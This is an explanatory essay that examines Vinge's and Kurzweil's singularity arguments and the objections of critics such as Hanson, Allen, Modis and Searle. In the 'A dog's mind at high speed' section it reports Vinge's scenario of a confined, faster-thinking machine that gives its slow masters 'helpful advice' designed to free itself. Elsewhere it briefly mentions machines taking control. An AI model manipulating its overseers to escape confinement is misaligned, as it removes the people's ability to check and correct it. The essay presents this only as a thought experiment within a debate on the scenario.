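# Objections to Singularitarian assumptions about simulation, technology and intelligence

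## What the singularity is and who disputes it

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to foresee or control. A Singularitarian expects such a point and usually wants to help bring it about safely. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the term its present sense, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil added predicted dates and growth curves. Their best-known critics, who disagree with one another almost as much as with Kurzweil, include a co-founder of Microsoft, a magazine editor, a physicist and a philosopher.

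### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of the word in this connection is in Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a mathematician and computing pioneer, about accelerating technology that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In mathematics, a "singularity" is a point where a function is undefined or otherwise irregular, as 1/x is at zero. Ulam described the conversation in a single sentence, which does not mention thinking machines. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, noted that von Neumann apparently had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

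Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, traces the idea of thinking machines to Alan Turing, who argued in 1951 that once machines could think at all, they would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) proposed a way this could happen. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. Engineers could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

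The version that people remember is three years younger. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument itself is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
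3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (The proviso can go missing. The quotation site organism.earth ends the sentence just before it.)

The argument doesn't specify how quickly machines would improve. A machine that needed forty years to design a successor one per cent better than itself would satisfy every step above without causing an explosion. Good had considered a related problem in a note to the 1962 essay, where he wondered whether a brain above a certain size might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as firms and countries can, though he thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. Directly after Good's last paragraph,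 an editor of the volume added one of the main objections to the singularity, that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecast on an estimate of the brain's computing power. According to the Social Science Research Council, in his book *Mind Children* (1988) he expected machines to equal humans within forty years, or by 2028. *The Universal Robot* explains the estimate. Robot vision programs detect edges and motion, as the retina does, and Moravec estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to do the retina's job at the same speed. From this he extrapolated that matching the whole brain would take ten trillion per second. His later *Robot Predictions Evolution* adds that he scaled up by counting neurons, and that he expected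 a $10,000 computer to reach ten trillion calculations per second by about 2020 or 2030.

Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists his January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In his 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he argued that faster machines would lead to superhuman intelligence, which would end useful prediction. He described four possible routes to it: computers that "wake up", networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

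Kurzweil bases his case on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technology speeds up exponentially because each stage supplies tools for the next. He told the radio programme Science Friday that in 1999 he had predicted that by 2029 machines would be able to do anything a human can and pass the Turing test, in which a judge who converses by text has to tell the machine from a person. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted that computers would pass the test "by the end of the 2020s", as quoted by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts. Kurzweil put the singularity itself at 2045, and he stood by both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). By the summer of 2026, some heads of AI companies were announcing that the singularity had already begun.

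### Three claims under one name

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI who had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, complained that people were using "singularity" for three separate ideas. For each idea, he described a modest "core" claim and a strong one.

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's idea. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further technological change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim adds that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive.

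The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, and technology that improves intelligence improves its own source, which creates a feedback loop. The strong claim concerns how powerful this feedback is. Yudkowsky compares it to nuclear fission, where a chain reaction grows only if each event triggers, on average, more than one further event. If each improvement leads to 0.9 further improvements of similar size, one improvement produces ten in total, counting itself, and the chain dies out. If each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements.

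The event horizon view of the singularity comes from Vinge. Its core claim is that smarter minds would make a future different in kind from anything people have known. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as smart. Yudkowsky regards this as the original meaning of "singularity" and credits Vinge with coining the word. But Ulam had used it in an obituary twenty-five years before Vinge's *Omni* piece, so Vinge at most gave an existing word a new sense.

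Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone who extends today's curves to 2099 is predicting what lies beyond a horizon that supposedly makes prediction impossible. They are also assuming that progress keeps its old pace after machines take over the work, which contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion claim.

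The evidence for these claims differs too. A chart showing forty years of steadily falling computing prices supports accelerating change, but it is very little evidence about whether a machine can redesign itself, because human engineers directed the work throughout. A laboratory whose AI systems speed up the design of their successors has evidence of a feedback loop, though not yet of one in which each improvement leads to a larger one. If the loop did turn out to be that strong, the forty-year chart would be no use for dating anything that came afterwards. The claim that we cannot predict what lies beyond the singularity needs a separate argument, because it is possible to predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. A club player cannot say where Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, will move next, but can say with some confidence who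 will win.

Vinge's essay uses all three ideas. He bases his date on the hardware trend, the speed of the change on the loop, and his conclusion on the horizon. A critic who refutes the trend removes the basis for his date but still has to answer the other two ideas.

### Curves, chips and nerve cells

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period, so the doubling time stays fixed. Something that doubles every two years is 32 times its original size after ten years and 1,024 times after twenty. Kurzweil illustrates this in *Turing's Prophecy* with the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The full board comes to about 18 million trillion grains, but the first half holds only about four billion, so the emperor has little cause for concern at that point.

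An exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense. It is finite at every date, and no point on it differs in kind from any other, so any date given for "the singularity" on such a curve must depend on a threshold that somebody chose.

A logistic curve, or S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Suppose an exponential curve and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 both start at 1. The exponential curve runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, and the logistic curve runs roughly 1, 2, 3.9, 7.5, 13.9, 24.4, 39.3, 56.4. With only the first four readings and a measurement error of ten per cent, an observer could not tell which curve the data followed. Much of the dispute over technological trends stems from this difficulty.

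Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, the number would grow from 1,000 to 32,000 in ten years. The law does not predict what people will be able to do with those transistors.

Operations per second are the elementary calculations that a computer performs, or a brain is estimated to perform, each second. Moravec estimates ten trillion for the brain. A person doing one addition per second would take about 317,000 years to do that many.

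A neuron is a nerve cell, and a synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. If three neurons each signal to both of the others through a single synapse, there are six synapses in total. A hundred neurons wired the same way would have 9,900. Neurons in real brains do not all connect to one another, but the example shows why the number of neurons is a poor guide to the wiring. Good estimated that the human cortex has about ten billion neurons.

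### Three things that "simulation" can mean

"Simulation", like "singularity", has more than one meaning. The sense that matters most to Vinge is modelling the world in order to predict it. Evolution has to test changes on live animals, but people can run "what if's" in their heads. Vinge thought this let people solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution, and he expected machines to run such simulations much faster still. A weather forecast is a simulation of this kind, and its model can be crude as long as its predictions are accurate.

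Whole brain emulation is a different project from building a human-level machine. It means modelling a particular brain closely enough that the model does what that brain would have done. How much detail this takes is an open question, and the answer affects how much computing power is needed. In a 1998 article on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec divided 100 trillion instructions per second (by then his figure for the brain) among 100 billion neurons and got 1,000 instructions per second for each. He conceded that this was probably too little to simulate an actual neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in that second. His estimate for human-level machines assumed efficient programs that do the neurons' job by other means, so it doesn't apply to copying a particular brain.

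People also use the word for making a mind by running such a model. This requires substrate independence, the thesis that a mind depends on the pattern of processing, not the material that carries it out. Observing the machine's behaviour cannot show whether the thesis is true, because believers and sceptics can expect the same behaviour.

Success in one sense does not imply success in the others. A perfect emulation of a human brain would be no better at forecasting typhoons than the original brain. The arguments also rely on different senses. Anyone who hopes to outlive their body through mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer, needs substrate independence to be true. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on it, because to start, it needs only a machine that behaves as if it were designing better machines. Good considered the objection that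 machines cannot have motives because they feel no pleasure or pain, and his first answer was that homing missiles behave as if they had motives.

### What the critics concede

Critics of the singularity differ in how much of the idea they accept. Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder, accepted that machine minds might come but expected them much later than Kurzweil does. He and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, an effect they called the "complexity brake".

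Others doubt the prediction of runaway progress. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, criticizes what he calls "thinkism", the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems without slow work in the physical world. Theodore Modis, a physicist who turned to forecasting, argues that technological growth follows S-curves and levels off.

The philosopher John Searle denies that computation alone makes a mind, however well the program performs. Vinge names him alongside the physicist Roger Penrose, who goes further and thinks human minds do some things that no computation can.

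| Critic | Assumption in dispute | What the objection leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and Greaves | Understanding of intelligence keeps pace with computing power | Machine minds at a later date |
| Modis | A technological trend holds like a law | Capable machines, if they arrive before the curve flattens |
| Kelly | Fast thought can replace experiment | Machines that think better than people |
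| Searle | Running the right program makes a mind | Machines that behave exactly as people do |

These critics cannot all be right, so counting them as votes against the singularity is a mistake. If Searle is right, the software research Allen was waiting for will never produce a mind. If Modis is right and the ceiling is low enough, the singularity will not arrive even at the later date Allen expected. Kelly's objection, that laboratory work would hold up even a superhuman thinker, matters only once such a thinker exists, which Allen thinks is a long way off.

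It is also odd that Vinge lists Searle's position as a reason the singularity might never come, because a machine that understood nothing could still design a better chip. If in 2029 a program outdid every human engineer at designing its own successor, Allen's timetable would be in serious doubt. Searle could still hold the position he held in 1980, and Kelly would still ask how long the successor took to manufacture.

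## Vinge's argument from faster machines to the end of prediction

Vinge never laid out his 1993 essay as a formal argument. He mixed the reasoning with analogies, remarks on science fiction and a list of research projects he would like to see. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Superhuman intelligence could arrive by any of four routes (computers, networks, human-computer links and biology), and all but the last depend largely on better hardware.
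2. Hardware has improved at a steady rate for decades and will go on doing so.
3. If engineers can build a machine as intelligent as a person, a more intelligent one will follow soon afterwards.
4. Every advance in automation gives its owner such an edge over rivals that no government can stop the process.
5. So superhuman intelligence will arrive, probably between 2005 and 2030.
6. Superhuman minds will speed up progress, including progress in making still more intelligent minds.
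7. So people's models of the future will fail at that point, and nobody can foresee what comes after it.

Vinge offered the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but it is a good reason only if the routes can fail separately. If each of the four had an even chance of success and they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 94 per cent. If all four succeeded or failed together, depending on the hardware, it would be 50 per cent. In notes written in 2003 and included in a reprint of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (2013), Vinge added that the biological route also depends on hardware, though indirectly, which makes the argument more fragile than a list of four routes suggests.

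Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, described the singularity as the scenario in which exponential growth continues at least long enough to create humanity's successors. The hardware trend therefore doesn't have to last forever. To refute this scenario, a critic has to show that the growth will end before those successors exist, not just that it must end someday.

Vinge's argument from competition doesn't show that the singularity is unavoidable. He thought a ban would merely ensure that somebody else got the machines first. He also expected that any built-in rules strict enough to be safe would produce a weaker machine, which would lose out to unrestricted ones. This reasoning works for governments that see a superhuman machine as an advantage, but a government that expected the machine to destroy its owner as well would have no reason to race for it. The outcome therefore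 depends on what governments believe. The argument also doesn't show that such machines are possible, and Vinge was careful to write only that if the singularity *can* happen, it will.

### Trials in the world, in the head and in the machine

Vinge based his expectation of faster progress on a comparison with evolution, in which, he wrote, the world acts as its own simulator. Natural selection can test whether thicker fur helps hares only after some hares grow it and winter comes. People can solve the same problem faster by imagining the winter and putting on a coat. Vinge expected machines to run such simulations faster still, making the new era as different from human history as people are from the lower animals.

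The analogy works only if the speed of trials is what limits progress, and if the trials are accurate. Natural selection is slow, but its trials contain no modelling error, because the hares face a real winter. A trial run in the head or on a computer is only as good as the model behind it. If each step of a simulation has a 99 per cent chance of being right, a chain of a hundred steps has about a 37 per cent chance of being right throughout. Running the chain a million times faster only produces wrong answers sooner, unless somebody checks them against the world. Kelly's objection to the whole idea is about how far fast thought can go without such checks.

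*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) questioned the analogy directly. Hanson, an economist, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

When commentators doubted that change would be so fast, Vinge mostly restated the analogy. In *Singularity*, a post to the list, Hanson (1998) took the analogy to mean that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors, and saw two problems. Progress sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, even though the processors, human brains, got no faster. Over the following century, computers became vastly faster, but economic growth did not increase much.

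The programmer Hal Finney defended Vinge in the selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He pointed out that machine simulations could also be larger and more detailed than anything in a human head, and gave the example of Deep Blue, which could examine billions of chess positions with perfect accuracy. He also suggested that there might be a threshold, and that computers might have made little difference so far because their total power was still tiny compared with that of human brains, which would no longer be true in a few decades. Hanson answered that even if total computing power were what mattered, and it kept growing at the current rate, the result might be a doubling every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. He added that there had always been more ideas than society could put into practice.

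Hanson's point about prehistory does little to weaken Vinge's argument, since Vinge can agree that other things besides processor speed accelerate progress. The point about computers is harder to answer. A threshold would explain the disappointing growth so far, but until somebody estimates where it lies, any amount of disappointing growth is compatible with it. Deep Blue isn't much help to Vinge either. It could simulate chess perfectly because the rules of chess are short and completely known, which is not true of a cell or an economy.

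### A dog's mind at high speed

Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results before anyone used them. To show why this would fail, Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut up at home with little access to outside data, under masters who think a million times more slowly. Five years of the prisoner's plotting would take less than three minutes of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. He called such a mind, human in design but much faster, "weak superhumanity".

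"Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind, and Vinge admitted it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of being a dog. He clearly thought not, though he allowed that the result might differ if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

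Vinge's example of a dog mind run at high speed seriously weakens his argument, because it concedes that speed alone is not enough. Faster hardware makes a given mind faster, but somebody still has to rewire that mind to make it smarter, and the hardware trend doesn't show when that will happen. Yet Vinge believed that the best guesses about the world after the singularity come from thinking about strong superhumanity. His conclusion that prediction fails therefore depends on a kind of mind that the hardware trend, his main evidence, doesn't support. A person sped up a million times would be formidable but still partly predictable, because psychologists and historians already know a fair amount about what people want and how they go about getting it.

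The best reply on Vinge's behalf is that people, unlike dogs, study minds, so a fast human-like mind might work out how to rewire itself. That may be true, but it depends on how hard the research is and whether intelligence can multiply itself, which is a separate argument.

The philosopher Max More raised this difficulty in 1998. He found human-level machines fairly plausible but superintelligence much less so. Vinge replied that most people he met had the opposite difficulty, and he spent most of his answer on a future in which even human-level machines never arrive. His 1993 essay doesn't resolve the difficulty either, since its only sentence on the step from human-level to superhuman machines says there is "little doubt" about it.

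### Vinge's own doubts

Vinge expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so he thought machines would probably wake up only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He was also unsure how powerful the brain is. He described a 1992 workshop at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, whose participants generally agreed that minds could exist on nonbiological material but disagreed about the hardware. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most agreed with Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

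If computing power doubles every two years, closing a thousandfold gap takes about 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap about 66. The disagreement over neurons could therefore move the date of parity from about 2012 to about 2058.

Vinge himself thought the singularity might never come if neurons are that powerful, or if Penrose or Searle is right. Better chips need more complex designs, and if engineers could not automate the design work, he expected hardware performance to begin to level off in the early 2000s. There would be very powerful machines and wonderful signal processing, but nothing would ever "wake up". He wrote that this would be the end of progress, though people would probably regard it as a golden age.

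By 1998 Vinge considered software the likeliest obstacle. He proposed, half in jest, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then add the same fixed amount to the software's, so hardware 1,024 times better would add only ten such increments. Vinge didn't claim that this was true, and he called his wording a bungle because it left "effectiveness" undefined, but he took the possibility seriously. When he ranked his scenarios that September, a very sudden singularity came first and no singularity came second, because people might never learn to manage complexity. In his 2003 notes, he called this the strongest argument against the singularity.

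Vinge also suggested how to tell which future was coming. If programmers went on building large systems by deterministic software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, the singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. This was a good guess. Since the early 2010s, the leading AI systems have been neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming their behaviour line by line. But this doesn't show that the singularity is coming, because the new methods may also have limits.

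*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) gives the fullest list of symptoms. The talk describes an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which the singularity still has not happened by 2040. First, software projects would fail so badly that their owners could only abandon them. Attempts at total automation would go spectacularly wrong (a bug in an automatic flight-control system might send a dozen aircraft to the same point). Buyers would then lose interest in faster chips that nobody could use properly, manufacturers would slow down, and Moore's law would fail without any evident physical barrier. Materials research would then stagnate, partly for lack of new computers. Data storage would be among the last things to stop improving, leaving enormous databases and no software to make good use of them.

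Nearly two decades later, demand for advanced chips has not fallen away, so this sequence has not happened so far. Vinge did not expect it to, and said in the same talk that he still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. The rest of the talk was about how people might live without a singularity, whether under a renewed threat of nuclear war, in a long golden age, or through repeated cycles of collapse and recovery. He found the cycles much more plausible than the golden age.

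### Whether anyone can see past the singularity

In 2007 Vinge compared a human imagining events after the singularity to a flatworm imagining opera. But he had been describing those events since 1993. In his original essay that year, he expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at varying bandwidths, some far higher than speech allows, and to copy and merge pieces of themselves. He also listed human extinction as a possibility. He would have had no grounds for these claims if nothing about the new era were knowable.

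Most of the 1998 discussion of this point was about whether superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Hanson rejected this idea. He held that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking seriously about the subject, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it that way.

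Finney addressed the analogy with animals. Insects may understand nothing, but their instincts contain a kind of model of the world that works tolerably well on humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people trying to catch them, and lice and cockroaches have thrived in human society. Finney argued that even if people were like insects to superhuman minds, they might still predict the parts of those minds' behaviour that mattered to them.

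The butterfly example shows that a huge gap in intelligence doesn't rule out all prediction, but it is less comforting than Finney makes it sound. A butterfly's instincts help it escape a hand or a net but are useless against insecticide. Natural selection shaped those instincts over a very long history of contact with large animals, whereas people would meet the first superhuman mind without any such history.

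The physicist Michael Nielsen looked for things that no mind could do. Vinge recalled once suggesting that any goal people could state and measure objectively might be attainable after the singularity. He accepted that Nielsen had found good examples of clear goals that were not attainable. Such limits would still hold after the singularity, but knowing them does not show what a superhuman mind would do within them.

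Vinge conceded to Hanson that he had no "killer argument". His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, but with extraordinarily good intuition supplied by everything beneath it. He was prepared to defend the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He explained that he had borrowed "singularity" from physics and mathematics to mean a place where a simple model breaks down, and that he never meant that anything would become infinite.

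Vinge's new wording is a large retreat from the last step of his original argument, because a less understandable future can still be forecast, only with wider margins of error. Hanson said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and found it hard to object much to the new wording. He thought the real disagreement was about time. Most thoughtful people, he thought, would grant that their descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years, but Vinge was suggesting that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson wanted an analysis to support that, and by the middle of September he had given up hope of getting one. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

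Vinge's 2003 notes leave open how long the transition to superhuman control would take. In a "hard takeoff" it takes a few hundred hours, and he thought this would be very hard to plan for. A "soft takeoff" takes decades, perhaps more than a century, so people have time to plan and experiment. The analogy with evolution is compatible with either speed.

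## Kurzweil's argument from accelerating returns

Vinge took the steady improvement of hardware as given and asked where it would lead. Kurzweil also wanted to know why hardware improves so steadily, and his answer is the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, stated it as a list of observations about evolution, which come down to four:

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods, and the next stage uses them. The process therefore speeds up exponentially, and so do its "returns", such as speed and cost-effectiveness.
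2. As the process becomes more effective, more resources go into it, so the rate of exponential growth also grows exponentially.
3. Biological evolution is a process of this kind, and technology continues it.
4. Any particular method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, grows exponentially until it exhausts its potential. A new method then takes over and the growth goes on.

Chip design is an example of the first point, since engineers design each new generation of chips on computers that run on the current one. Kurzweil sees the same pattern in the distant past. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the animal body plans of the Cambrian period took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. Early tools and fire took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000, a major technical change took a century or two, and the World Wide Web took less than a decade.

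From this he concluded that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, complained that most forecasters ignore this and assume that the current pace will continue, which he calls the "intuitive linear" view. He recalled a debate in which a Nobel laureate predicted that self-replicating machines, built molecule by molecule, were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they needed a century of progress at today's rate, but said that this much progress would take only 25 calendar years.

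That is true only if each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end. Ten years at twice today's rate, ten at four times and five at eight times then make exactly 100 years of progress at today's rate. If the rate doubles smoothly, 25 years produce about 67. The same generous counting gives Kurzweil's best-known figure, 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, while smooth doubling gives about 15,000. The difference does little harm to his argument. A more serious problem is that he has data for computing prices but not for progress in general, which has no unit. The ten-year doubling is therefore his own judgement of how often important changes occur.

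### A chain of S-curves

Exponential growth usually stops when something runs out. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run short of food and space. Kurzweil accepts that single technologies behave like this. He called Moore's law an S-curve and expected it to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. But he did not expect computing to stop improving with it, because he counted the integrated circuit as the fifth technology in a series:

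1. electromechanical calculators, such as those that processed the 1890 US census
2. computers built from relays (switches worked by electromagnets), such as Turing's wartime codebreaking machine
3. vacuum-tube computers, such as the one with which the broadcaster CBS predicted Eisenhower's election in 1952
4. computers built from separate transistors, which guided the first space launches
5. integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip

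In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil described how one computing technology gave way to the next. Engineers made vacuum tubes smaller every year until they could not shrink them further without losing the vacuum. Computing kept improving because transistors replaced tubes. He expected the sixth technology to replace flat chips with three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

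If each technology makes computing a thousand times cheaper before it levels off, and its successor starts from there, five in a row make computing 10^15 times cheaper. On a chart where each step up the side means multiplying by ten, the five S-curves form a nearly straight line, which is how exponential growth looks on such a chart.

This works only if each successor is ready on time. If transistors had arrived twenty years late, the chart would have a long flat stretch in the middle, and nothing about S-curves rules that out. Kurzweil points out that computing has already made the change four times. That is some evidence that a fifth change will succeed, but not much. He also argues that an evolutionary process needs only two resources, its own accumulated results and the variety of its surroundings, and that neither is likely to run out. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit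 on computing, but doesn't expect anyone to approach it this century.

Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers on a logarithmic chart and found that the line still curved upward. Speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000. He calls this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate is itself growing exponentially.

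### The equations

The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), tries to derive this pattern from three quantities:

- V, the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost
- W, the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers
- t, time

The simplest version makes two assumptions. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

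V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. The more knowledge there is, the faster it grows, in strict proportion, and the solution is ordinary exponential growth:

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

W₀ is the initial knowledge and e is about 2.718. If c₁c₂ were 0.35 per year, knowledge and computing power would both double about every two years, indefinitely.

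Since the doubling time in his data shrinks, Kurzweil adds a fourth quantity, N, the resources that people devote to computing. He assumes that N grows exponentially too, as N = c₃e^(c₄t), and that new knowledge depends on the total amount of computing, N times V. The equation becomes

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

and its solution has one exponential inside another:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

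(In 2001 Kurzweil had printed a different formula and called that double exponential as well, but its exponent grows only with the square of time.)

Everything up to this point is assumption. The two proportionalities together imply exponential growth, and adding exponentially growing resources makes the growth double exponential. Kurzweil considers the first proportionality conservative, because separate innovations, such as a better circuit and a better algorithm, multiply each other's effects. The second is harder to accept, because it means that doubling computing power doubles the rate at which new knowledge is produced, regardless of how long engineers need to think, build factories and test chips.

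The data come in separately. Kurzweil fitted this curve to the machines of the twentieth century, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve gives 10⁻⁵ calculations per second for 1900, or roughly one a day, and about 2.5 billion per second for 2000. Its doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to just over 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. The projections for the twenty-first century are extrapolated from this curve.

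Kurzweil's curve and equations don't fit well together. In the model, the growth rate of computing power equals c₁c₂N, so it is proportional to spending on computing. If the doubling time fell from three years to one, the growth rate tripled, so spending must have tripled too. Kurzweil put that spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. The model therefore implies that people were spending over $300 billion a year on computing in the days of mechanical calculators and relays, which is absurd. He could fix this by assuming that each extra dollar buys less knowledge than the last. But the speed of growth would then depend on how quickly those returns diminish, and the appendix has no term for that.

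The result also depends heavily on the assumed growth rule. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec worked through a case like Kurzweil's, in which computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, and got exponential growth. He then supposed that the number of computers also rises with knowledge, so that total computing power rises as the square of knowledge. In that case, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. For example, if dW/dt = W² and W starts at 1, then W = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and infinity at t = 1.

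| Assumed growth rate of knowledge (dW/dt) | Result |
|---|---|
| c₁c₂W | Exponential growth with a fixed doubling time |
| c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W | Double exponential growth |
| W + W ln W | Double exponential growth |
| W² | Infinite knowledge at a finite date |

Kurzweil's appendix includes the W² case too. He rejects it because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because his data look double exponential. He prefers the rule with the logarithm, arguing that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n log n. Those are sensible reasons, but they mean he chose the equation to suit the data, so it can't count as independent evidence that the trend will continue.

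### What a brain costs

To turn the curve into a forecast about minds, Kurzweil needs to know how much computing a brain does. His estimate multiplies three numbers:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

The estimate assumes that the brain does most of its computing in the connections between neurons. Kurzweil called it "conservatively high", and it is 2,000 times Moravec's original estimate of ten trillion, which assumed efficient programs. Kurzweil agreed that such programs could need much less computing. He cited the engineer Lloyd Watts's software model of human hearing as an example of simulations that need about a thousandth of the computing that the neurons they replace could theoretically do.

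The 2005 appendix gives two other figures, 10^16 calculations per second for reproducing what each region of the brain does and about 10^19 for simulating the important details of every neuron and connection.

Kurzweil gave several dates for when $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing. His Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) gives one, and his interview the following year gives another.

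| Text | Calculations per second | When $1,000 buys them |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 essay, results of the formula | 2 × 10^16 | About 2023 |
| 2001 essay, in the discussion | 2 × 10^16 | About 2020 |
| 2005 appendix | 10^16 | About 2023 |
| Scientific American | 2 × 10^16 | About 2020 |
| Computer History Museum | 10^16 | 2019 |

The dates 2019 and 2020 amount to the same prediction. If computing power per dollar doubles every year and $1,000 buys 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2020, it buys half as many in 2019. (A timeline in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, is less tidy and pairs the lower figure with 2020.)

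The size of the brain estimate doesn't explain the gap between 2020 and 2023, because doubling the estimate moves the date on the fitted curve by only about eleven months at that point. The two dates seem to have different origins. In 2001 Kurzweil described 2020 as consistent with his earlier predictions, whereas 2023 comes from the formula. For 2020 the formula gives about 10^15 calculations per second, a ninth of the lower brain estimate. Three years is a small difference in a forecast made two decades ahead, but readers who saw only the earlier dates did not see the result of the published derivation.

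### From fast hardware to minds

In *The Singularity*, a talk published by the website Edge, Kurzweil granted that the software was more controversial than the hardware and that without it "you just have an extremely fast calculator". He plans to take the software from the brain.

Researchers would begin with a frozen brain, cut it into very thin slices and record every neuron, every connection and the chemicals at each synapse. Later, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries of a living brain and scan it from inside. Kurzweil expected such robots by about 2030.

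The next stage is to work out from the scans how each region processes information. Kurzweil doesn't think this requires copying every connection, because each region is very repetitive. He also argues that the genome is too small to specify a very complicated design. His main example was Watts's model of hearing. In 2009 he said that researchers had modelled about 20 regions, and he expected models of the whole brain by 2029. In the Edge talk, about eight years earlier, he had counted "several dozen". He may have been counting different things, but these totals are poor evidence that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially.

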